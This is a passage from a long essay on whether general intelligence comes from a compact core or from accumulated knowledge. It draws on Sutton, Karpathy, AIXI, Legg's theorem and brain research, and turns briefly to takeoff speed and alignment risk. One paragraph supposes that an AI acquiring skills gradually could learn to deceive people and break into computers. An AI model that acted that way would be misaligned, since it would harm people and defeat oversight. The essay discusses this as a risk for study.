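Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The program learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for the importance of architecture, because the new program had a simpler design and played better without using what people had learned about Go over the centuries. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but saw no reason to think it was close to the last one that general AI would need.

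Hanson's reply seems right about what the program could show. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play a huge number of practice games and determine the winner of each one. This makes human knowledge of Go unusually easy to replace. Human knowledge of business is harder to replace, because nobody can start a company a million times overnight to find out what works.

### Broad ability without a general mind

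In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, used the accumulation view to describe a different kind of advanced AI. He noted that developers build AI systems to provide particular services, such as translating a text or designing a chip. As AI takes over more of the development work, he argued, producing a new service for almost any task should become quick and cheap. Together, these services could then do anything a general AI could, including learning new tasks, because one of them would be developing new services.

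Each service in Drexler's proposal would have a limited job and limited resources, so none would need long-term plans for the world. Drexler accepted that somebody could still build a single agent with broad goals, but he thought they would gain little from it. That is the most doubtful part of his proposal, because running a company means keeping track of hundreds of connected decisions for years, and a customer may well pay for one system that does this instead of a separate service for each decision. LLMs also fit the proposal only partly, since a single one can translate, write code and summarise a contract.

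Steven Pinker objects to the concept of general intelligence. In Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, whether a basketball tactic is intelligent depends on whether the team wants to win or lose, and may also depend on whether it plays by professional or college rules. He infers that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and expects AI to bring only better and better gadgets.

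The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. A satellite navigation system takes the address as an input, so it can find a route to any address without a separate method for each one. Pinker says that using information means performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities, which are the same whatever the goal is. Someone who believes in a compact core could accept this as a description of that core.

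The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Pinker with the example of a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance didn't extend to world politics, that a thousandfold speedup barely helps with a search through exponentially many theories, and that experiments would still take time. Aaronson thought the point about search didn't apply to his example, because the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. The point about experiments is harder to answer, and it also applies if general intelligence has a compact core.

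Aaronson's best example in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* is the computer. He points out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have laughed at the idea of a single device for playing music, keeping a calendar, talking to friends and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been wrong about the device, but programmers had to write separate software for each use, and there is now an enormous amount of it. The universal machine itself was simple, and most of its abilities came from this accumulated software.

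### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They reject the book's claim that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligent AI, because they expect a long range of intermediate cases. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They argue that AIs will spend time in this range, and that people will be able to observe problems and fix them. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

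They ask in their essay why anyone should expect a sharp line between AIs too weak to be dangerous and AIs too strong to stop. A compact core of intelligence would be one reason, and they don't say what intelligence consists of, so their reply depends on the accumulation view or some other argument for gradual progress. The essay also contains no dates, and Barnett's and Erdil's earlier forecasts were about twenty years apart.

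Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further on a podcast, saying that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains come close to this. He also found it amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all.

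Hassabis's appeal to computability proves little, since even Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, is universal in this sense. The invention of chess is better evidence because it is something people have done.

LeCun's position is also less of an accumulation view than it sounds. He gives a fairly compact description of intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and planning with those predictions. He also accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", a remark discussed in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. Such a machine would count as general AI by the definition used here. He disagrees with Hassabis mainly about the word "general". Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both men said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it.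 The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026) reports that Hassabis said later that year that general AI was possible within five years. LeCun has called predictions of one or two years "completely delusional".

### What the view implies for dates and risk

The accumulation view is compatible with general AI arriving soon. Lenat and Feigenbaum held it and thought human-level knowledge might take only twenty years. The date depends on how many parts there are and how fast developers can add them. A network trained on most of the internet acquires them far faster than Cyc's staff could add them.

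This view implies a long gap between the first impressive abilities and the last necessary ones. Suppose that a job requires twenty separate skills and a machine has a 95 per cent chance of having each one. If these chances are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of being able to do the whole job. Similarly, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies are building in skills such as using a browser, and argues that most jobs also require skills specific to one company, which AIs have no good way to pick up.

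If general ability is built from many parts, progress should usually be gradual, but a classic text of this view describes a possible exception. In it, Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that the more a program knows, the faster it can learn, and they compared their early programs to a campfire too small and isolated to start a major blaze. If they were right, accumulation could lead to a sudden takeoff once a system passed some threshold of knowledge. Cyc is evidence against the threshold they proposed, but it doesn't rule out others.

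Pinker expects each kind of AI system to have its own dangers, from unemployment to fraud, and each danger to need its own mix of policies and patches. If Hanson's forecast is right, no single project will get far enough ahead to overpower the rest. These are good reasons for lower estimates of catastrophe, but a system that acquired skills one at a time could still learn to deceive people and break into computers, and could use those skills together. Gradual progress gives people warnings, which help only if people act on them.

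### Unfamiliar work

The standard reply to the accumulation view, which Yudkowsky and Byrnes both rely on, is that people can do work that nothing in their brains was made for. One reader in the discussion of LeCun's views said that a person can learn almost anything, though not everything, because there is only time to master a few fields.

Lenat and Feigenbaum anticipated this reply. They imagined somebody accidentally drilling a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine could still cut large parts but that small ones might fall through, even if they had never thought about such a hole. An expert system for scheduling the factory's machines could not work this out. Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed the difference to people's huge stock of everyday knowledge about holes, sizes and falling objects. They also treated analogy as a large family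 of special methods for different kinds of situation, rather than as one general power.

This explains fairly well how an adult copes with a broken machine, but not how she came to know so much. By Lenat and Feigenbaum's own argument, someone who knows very little should learn very slowly, yet babies start with no everyday knowledge of milling machines, barns or horses and learn about all of them. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw this difficulty and answered that newborn brains are far from blank and that evolution has prepared them to learn the kinds of facts worth learning, but they left the details aside as probably "beyond the scope of twentieth century science".

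## The view that the learner is simple and what it learns is not

According to the simple-learner view, a short learning procedure can turn a newborn who can't tell a horse from a barn into an adult who designs milling machines, but no short description captures what that adult knows. People who hold this view agree with Yudkowsky and Byrnes that one general mechanism can lead to competence in nearly every field, and with Lenat that the competence itself is a vast amount of detail. Unlike Lenat, they would leave the machine to collect that detail.

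### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding outcomes), wrote the best-known statement of this view, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He found the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Eventually somebody overtook them with a general method that could use far more computation, which had become cheap in the meantime.

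In the 1970s, for example, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their programs, but they lost to statistical programs that used less knowledge of speech and more calculation. The same happened in computer vision, and Sutton also cites chess and Go as examples. Chess is a weaker example, because Deep Blue also relied on chess knowledge supplied by people.

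Sutton concludes that search and learning are the methods that keep improving as computation grows. He also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only the methods for discovering them.

The history supports Sutton's claim about learning better than his claim about complexity. Hand-made knowledge may have failed because the researchers got it wrong, and a short, correct theory of objects might still exist. Sutton asserts that none does but gives little argument for this.

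Temporal difference learning, a method Sutton helped to invent, shows how short a learning rule can be. A chess program keeps an estimate, V, of its chance of winning from each position. After each move, it adjusts its estimate for the position it has just left:

V(before) ← V(before) + α × [V(after) − V(before)].

Suppose the program estimates a 50 per cent chance of winning, takes a rook, and now estimates 70 per cent. If the learning rate α is 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52 per cent. The increase also counts in favour of taking the rook, long before the game ends. At the end, the actual result replaces V(after). The rule would work just as well for backgammon, and Sutton thinks people use something similar when they spend ten years building a company. Everything specific to chess is in the estimates, and there are far too many positions to list, so the program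 needs a large network to produce the estimates.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton doubts that LLMs are as clear an example of the bitter lesson as they seem. In an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that LLMs use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the lesson.

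Sutton objected that an animal does something, sees what happens and adjusts, whereas an LLM learns what a person would say. Once an LLM is in use, its weights don't change in response to what happens. Patel replied that an LLM already makes predictions that can turn out wrong when it predicts the next word, and that developers also reward LLMs for solving maths problems, which they could by then do at the level of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but said that it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

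Patel asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and add experience. Sutton answered that nothing rules this out in principle, but people who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it and lost. He admitted he was speculating about why. Later he called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that might not hold for the next 70 years. AlphaGo Zero supports his view, although practice is much harder to get in business than in Go.

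Sutton and the LLM developers therefore disagree mainly about where the data should come from. He thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. For example, a new employee has to learn what a particular client likes, rather than what the average client likes. This is a reason for machines to keep learning on the job, and also to think that the learned content will always be large.

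### Code, weights and text

Karpathy's microgpt is small enough to show all the parts of a language model side by side. Its 200 lines of code come to 10 kilobytes, at about 50 characters a line. Its 4,192 parameters, or weights, take up 17 kilobytes at four bytes each. Its training text is a list of 32,000 names, or about 220 kilobytes. The model learns to guess the next character from 27 possibilities. Karpathy reports that its error starts at about 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27, which means it is guessing blindly. After training on 1,000 names, the error is about 2.37, which is as good as choosing blindly from 11 characters.

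A large model is mostly microgpt with more parameters and more training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A parameter typically takes 16 or 32 bits, according to a University of New Mexico teaching page. At 16 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters would fill about 1.3 terabytes. LLMs train on trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, according to *LLM Catapult*. At roughly four characters per token, ten trillion tokens would fill 40 terabytes.

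| | microgpt | A large LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | 10 kilobytes | 400 kilobytes |
| Weights | 17 kilobytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| Training text | 220 kilobytes | 40 terabytes |

The 400-kilobyte figure is an estimate of the size of Karpathy's 8,000-line nanochat, used here in place of a laboratory's own code. The large model's program is 40 times the size of the small model's, while its weights are about 80 million times the size. A laboratory needs much more software to coordinate thousands of chips, but even a gigabyte of code would be less than a thousandth of the size of the weights.

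So an LLM is simple in that its learning procedure is short, but not in how much it has learned. The 1.3 terabytes is only an upper limit on that learned content, and engineers can often store the weights in fewer bits with little loss. Describing the model as "this program applied to this text" isn't shorter either, because the text is about thirty times larger than the weights. But we can't tell from these sizes whether the weights contain a few principles of good reasoning. Those principles could take up a millionth of the file, and the rest could be details such as footballers' birthdays and French spelling.

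### The cognitive core

Karpathy has proposed a kind of model that would help to settle this. In a post that Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates to 27 June 2025, he described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", as quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. That October he told Patel that the core would be "stripped from knowledge" but would keep the algorithms and strategies for solving problems, as the consultancy Global Advisors quotes him. According to Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, he thought that in twenty years even a billion parameters might be enough for a productive conversation. If someone asked such a model for a fact, it might have to look it up, but it would detect that it lacked the answer.

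A billion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 gigabytes, which is about 670 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 but 200,000 times larger than microgpt's code. So even if Karpathy is right, his core would be much too big to count as a mechanism with a short description, unless someone found a way to compress it enormously. It would show that the ability to think can be separated from most facts, but still takes a lot of information to specify.

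One could test this by giving a small model a search engine and comparing it with a large model on unfamiliar problems. Lenat and Feigenbaum's theory predicts that the small model would do badly, because it takes a lot of knowledge to see what to look up. A doctor who has never heard of Lyme disease won't search for it when a patient with a rash mentions a camping trip.

Gawronsky thinks Karpathy's prediction has already come true, years early, and describes the largest models as blurry databases that waste their capacity on memory. But Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, starts from the fact that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was better at everything than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, including skills that don't depend on trivia, such as finding elegant solutions and staying coherent over long tasks. This comparison isn't a fair test of Karpathy's idea, because nobody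 had designed Sonnet 4 to forget facts and keep its reasoning. Goedecke also notes that laboratories make many small models by distillation, or training them to copy a larger one. Producing a small core this way would still require a large model and all of its training text.

### Culture as a source of competence

An engineer learns most of what she knows from other people, who learned most of it from others. Ngo emphasized this in notes he wrote during his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought it unlikely that our ancestors had acquired a very different algorithm since they diverged from chimpanzees, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the time was so short. He thought the difference in abilities came instead from larger brains, small adaptations that help children learn from others, and the culture children grow up in. He argued that chimpanzees have some general intelligence,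 but that they didn't evolve to apply it to technology because they had no accumulated culture to make this useful.

Ngo added that the growth of culture depends heavily on how faithfully people pass it on. If each generation passes on 90 per cent of what it knows and adds one new unit of knowledge, the total can never exceed ten units, because at that point each generation loses as much as it adds. If each generation passes on 99 per cent, the limit rises to a hundred units, even if people are no more inventive.

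Patel put a similar idea to Sutton, taken from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody can work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, because it takes a long series of steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Young hunters have to imitate their elders, perhaps with small changes of their own. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning and prediction that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

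Ngo's account explains why humans had modern brains for about 100,000 years before they had science, a gap that puzzled Tallinn. If competence lies largely in the culture, it could develop only as the culture built up. But the individual learner matters too. Byrnes points out that deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created a new one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, on the other hand, never learns to read.

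Ngo concluded from this that later AI systems can't make a sudden jump by gaining access to human culture, as he thinks our ancestors did, because AIs learn from that culture from the beginning.

### What sets the pace

A short learning procedure can still take a long time to develop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expects a slower takeoff than Byrnes does, made this point in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He wrote that much of a modern LLM has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey, but that it took many years of research and development to get this far.

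Some of those years probably went into waiting for bigger computers. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed key innovations of that period from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and others in the literature explained less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of at least 220. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same team, attributes most of the total gain to innovations whose savings grow with the amount of computation. If so, much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from running a few ideas on larger machines, as Sutton would expect.

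On the simple-learner view, the date of general AI depends mainly on how much data and computation it needs and how fast developers can get them. Byrnes collects three estimates of algorithmic progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in all three the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. That suggests steady progress, but it doesn't show how much computation general AI needs. The trend also may not last. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward. If companies stopped buying more chips, the algorithms might seem to stop improving too.

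The view also weakens one argument for high risk. Yudkowsky expects abilities to outpace alignment because he thinks abilities have a core and alignment doesn't. If abilities are also a mass of learned detail, alignment is at no special disadvantage. An LLM learns from the same text how people write contracts and what they think of cheating, and if it can learn contract law, it should be able to learn ordinary morality.

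But a system can know what people condemn and do it anyway, and the same text contains plenty of advice on how to cheat. The argument also depends on the system learning by imitating people. Sutton told Patel that the reward in his kind of system is arbitrary, and could be winning for a chess program or nuts for a squirrel. Such a system would learn its skills from experience, but its goals would depend on what its designers chose to reward. So the more developers train LLMs by rewarding results, the less they can rely on human text to supply good goals.

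### A better learner

Byrnes replies that the amounts of data and computation needed today are specific to LLMs. He expects a brain-like algorithm to reach human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could do it. He also thinks the long run of efficiency gains in LLMs comes largely from their dependence on data and computation, so it offers little guidance about a different kind of learner.

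The case for a learner that needs less data is strong. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words, while an LLM trained on ten trillion tokens gets tens of thousands of times as many. Some people answer that a child also takes in a lot of data through her eyes and ears. *LLM Catapult* argues that this is unconvincing because the raw number of bits is meaningless. An hour of looking at a wall, for example, sends a great many bits to the brain but teaches it almost nothing.

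The case for a learner that needs far less computation is weaker, because nobody has built one. Existing methods have improved a lot, though. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on more powerful chips. This elevenfold reduction came from several improvements to a familiar kind of model, and the most important ones work best at large scale. This is evidence that gradual engineering can produce better learners, but it doesn't rule out a single larger improvement.

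Even a perfect learner couldn't know a client's preferences before meeting the client, but a good employee learns them in a few weeks, from a few dozen conversations. If somebody found an algorithm that learned as efficiently, the supply of text and the number of data centres would no longer be much use for predicting when general AI will arrive.

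## What mathematics and brains show about how short a general learner can be

Mathematicians have an exact, one-line description of a general learner that needs very little data, but no computer can run it. The human brain is a working general learner that nobody knows how to describe exactly, and the best available limit on its complexity comes from the size of the human genome.

### A general agent in one equation

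In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, worked out how to predict any sequence that a computer program could generate. His method considers every program *p* whose output starts with the data so far, *x*, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, ℓ(*p*). The total weight, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents as a universal predictor, is

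M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)).

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever might be 20 bits long, while one that prints "01" five times and then only ones might be 30 bits long. Both fit the data, but the shorter program gets 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much weight, so the method strongly favours 0 as the next digit.

It also learns quickly. Suppose it always guesses the digit predicted by the programs with more total weight. Each mistake then rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less and can't fall below the weight of the shortest correct program, which is 2^(−K) if that program has K bits. The method therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

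An agent has to act as well as predict. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line formula for AIXI, an agent that receives an observation and a reward after each action and maximises its expected total reward:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that could be the agent's world, run on a universal computer, *U*. The last sum covers every *q* that, given the agent's actions *a*, would produce the observations *o* and rewards *r* in the agent's past and in the future it is considering. Each *q* has Solomonoff's weight, so simple worlds count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step, *k*, to the end of the agent's life at step *m*. The alternating max and Σ look ahead as a chess program does, picking the best action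 on the agent's turns and averaging over everything that could happen on the world's turns. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

With unlimited computation, this formula would be a compact core. It contains nothing about vision, language or physics, yet Hutter argues that AIXI could learn any learnable task. But even an agent with only two actions to choose from and a life of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible series of actions. It would also have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter calls AIXI more a theory than an algorithm. Researchers have built a drastically reduced version, which learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

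AIXI would start with essentially no knowledge of our world. Hutter writes that if it were put in a robot's body, it would need a teacher at first or it would run out of battery. He expects human intelligence to be messy to model, and claims a simple formula only for ideal rational behaviour.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable worlds, when simpler worlds have exponentially more weight. A specialist could still beat it in any one world. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed this weighted average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by definition.

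The formula is also incomplete until somebody chooses *U*. The choice matters little for Solomonoff's predictor. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), switching to another universal computer changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. The predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it eventually corrects its predictions.

An agent's beliefs affect which data it gets. Suppose "anyone who leaves this room will never be rewarded again" is a very short program in *U*'s language. AIXI might then never leave the room, and so never find out that this is false. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of universal computers that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also proves that AIXI can score close to the minimum for intelligence if the score is defined using a different computer from AIXI's own.

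So the equation shows that a general agent can have a short description if somebody picks a sensible *U*. Nobody has a proven rule for picking one, and the information used to choose it is part of the agent's design.

### What Legg proved

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be as short and general as Solomonoff's. He considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each next digit. He counted a program as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes, however much data, memory and time it needed.

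For any such *p*, somebody can write a second program that runs *p* on the sequence so far and then prints the opposite of its guess. This contrary program consists of *p* and a few extra lines, which take up *c* bits. Its output therefore has a description length of at most K(*p*) + *c*, and yet *p* gets every digit of it wrong. If *p* can learn every computable sequence with a description length of up to *n*, then this sequence must be more complex than *n*, which means that

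K(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

A computable predictor that can learn everything up to a complexity of *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits itself. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. Nearly all of its length encodes a single number, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that keep producing output forever, which no general procedure can calculate.

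Legg concluded that very powerful predictors are necessarily complex. But the theorem requires success on every sequence, and the same paper shows that a single short program can learn any sequence that, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ computing steps to reach its *n*th digit. The program runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts using the first one that matches the data. It can fail only on a sequence that keeps exceeding the limit, which by the 300th digit is already about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Weather, proteins and customers presumably don't produce such sequences, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short learner for the world we live in.

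But the short program is useless in practice. To predict the digit after the first hundred, it would need up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg's trick also works against faster predictors. Anyone with a copy of a practical predictor can use only slightly more computation than it does to generate a sequence that it always gets wrong. A poker opponent has a reason to do this to a forecaster, but natural processes aren't designed to defeat one. How much these blind spots matter depends on how often a learner faces opponents who understand it.

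Legg also proved that above a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, powerful predictors exist but nobody can prove that a particular program is one. He expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental. Deep learning has progressed this way, but the proof explains little about why, since it concerns guarantees that also cover sequences that take absurdly long to compute.

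### No free lunch

A different theorem seems to rule out general learners altogether. Suppose someone has examined eight of ten mushrooms and knows which of the eight are poisonous. Each of the other two could be poisonous or safe, so there are four possibilities. If all four are equally likely, any method of guessing, even flipping a coin, gets one of the two right on average. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 extends this to data of any size. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the examples, every learner is right half the time on cases it hasn't seen.

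Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems don't come from such an even mixture. Nearly all possible labellings are noise with no short description, and nobody could learn them. Real data have structure, and neural networks lean towards structured answers. To show how much this helps, they use an existing bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

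error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

Here K is the length in bits of the rule the network has learned, after compression, and *n* is the number of training examples. If a rule compresses to 1,000 bits and the network learned it from 10,000 examples, then with 99 per cent confidence its error rate on new cases is at most 19 percentage points higher than in training. With 100,000 examples, that limit falls to 6 points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so even a huge network can be reliable if the rule it has learned is simple.

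Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a network designed for photographs. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks into an image, with one pixel per column, and trained the network to predict the outcome. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the design was poorly suited to the task. The network still predicted well, and the bound accounted for most of its success.

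Researchers also had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate sequences of ten binary symbols before any training, when its weights were still random. It produced simple repeating patterns exponentially more often than complicated ones, and the trained model had an even stronger bias towards them. The bias towards simplicity is therefore partly built into the model's design, which takes very little code to write down.

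Choosing a design needn't add much information either. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that one could test 100 million models on 20,000 examples, pick the best, and still expect its measured error to be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Goldblum and colleagues also mention a good image-recognition model whose code fits into 280 characters.

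This is strong evidence for the simple-learner view, but it has two limits. First, researchers had already collected the datasets and found them worth learning, and predicting whether a flight will be late is much easier than running an airline. Second, data can be highly compressible without being simple. In Hutter's contest to compress text from Wikipedia, the best entry by 2024 had reduced one gigabyte to about 111 megabytes, which is still a great deal of information. The bias towards simplicity helps a network find the patterns in that text, but there are still many of them.

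In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) objects to treating this bias as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. He points out that for any learning algorithm, some choice of universal computer makes it count as such an approximation. Any approximation that can actually be run also loses the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive. In his view, each real learner has assumptions that suit some data and not others, and researchers should identify those assumptions.

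He is right that we learn almost nothing about a system from being told it "approximates AIXI", so describing AI progress in those terms doesn't make it evidence for a compact core. But his argument allows for a short set of assumptions that suits nearly everything people care about. Goldblum and colleagues' results give some support to this possibility. They also note that current designs fall short, because a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, does a limited amount of computation for each input and so can't run many short algorithms that would generalise well.

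### The size of the genome

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries at most 2 bits, which puts the whole genome at no more than about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People have two copies, but they are nearly identical. Since the genome contains the instructions for building a brain that can learn, its size looks like a limit on how complex the design of a general learner needs to be. The genome is about 1,700 times smaller than the weights of DeepSeek-V3.

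But 775 megabytes would be 15.5 million lines of code at 50 characters a line, roughly 2,000 times as many as in Karpathy's nanochat. Much of the genome probably does nothing. The Zoonomia project, which compared 240 species of mammals, estimated in 2023 that natural selection preserves about a tenth of it. That would leave around 80 megabytes, or 1.6 million lines, including the instructions for the rest of the body. The design of the brain could take up most of this or very little of it. An argument that the design is simple needs a reason to think it takes up far less than 80 megabytes.

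*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how loosely the size of a genome can limit the complexity of a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold around 200 million bits, over 2,000 times as many, so nobody could estimate the complexity of the worm's brain from the size of its genome.

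The genome also isn't a complete description. It works only inside a living cell, much as a program runs only on a computer that can interpret its language. The cell's machinery and the womb also contribute information, though nobody has measured how much.

The genome is too small to list the connections in an adult brain. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list for the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, would need at least 10¹⁵ bits, around 160,000 times what the genome can hold. So the genome must contain rules for growing connections, and experience must supply much of the detail.

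Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments show that compressed instructions can carry particular skills, so the genome may have room for more than a general learning rule. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, together with a much smaller network, a "genome" that generated the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joined. A genome 322 times smaller than the full network produced a network that classified 94 per cent of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, the resulting network classified 79 per cent correctly.

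The compression didn't make the network more general. A network started from the digit genome learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one started from random weights. In a harder test with colour photographs, the early layers did help with a new task, reading house numbers. But when the network learned to classify the photographs themselves, the genome gave it only a head start and didn't make it learn faster afterwards. A small genome is therefore compatible with a brain full of inherited special-purpose skills.

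### How uniform the cortex is

*Foom & Doom 1* treats the cortex as proof that a simple core exists, partly because its author thinks the cortex runs one learning algorithm throughout. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In 1957 he reported that vertically stacked cells in a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch, as if they formed a column. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex, which makes up most of the human brain, performs the same basic operation everywhere. On this account, one area processes sight and another sound because they receive different signals.

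Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT tested this on newborn ferrets, whose optic nerves are still growing towards their targets. They cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the hearing cortex, and removed some of the optic nerve's usual targets. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the hearing cortex received visual signals as the animals grew up.

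In 2000 the group reported that many cells in the rewired hearing cortex responded to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. The rewired cells were about as selective as normal visual cells, and those that preferred the same angle clustered together. But the clusters formed a less orderly map than in a normal visual cortex, and the pattern of longer connections within the area was between those usual for hearing and sight.

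The group also tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. During training, the lights appeared where the ferrets could see them with the normal side of the brain. When the researchers then showed lights that the ferrets could detect only with the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They could also tell fine stripes from a plain pattern, though less sharply than with normal sight.

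These experiments show that the signals an area receives strongly influence what it becomes. Mountcastle's proposal predicts this result, which would be surprising if each area had its own inherited program for a single sense. But the remaining differences suggest that the hearing cortex wasn't entirely interchangeable with the visual cortex. Both areas also analyse patterns from a sense organ, so the experiments don't show whether the same circuit could learn to plan a journey or understand a joke.

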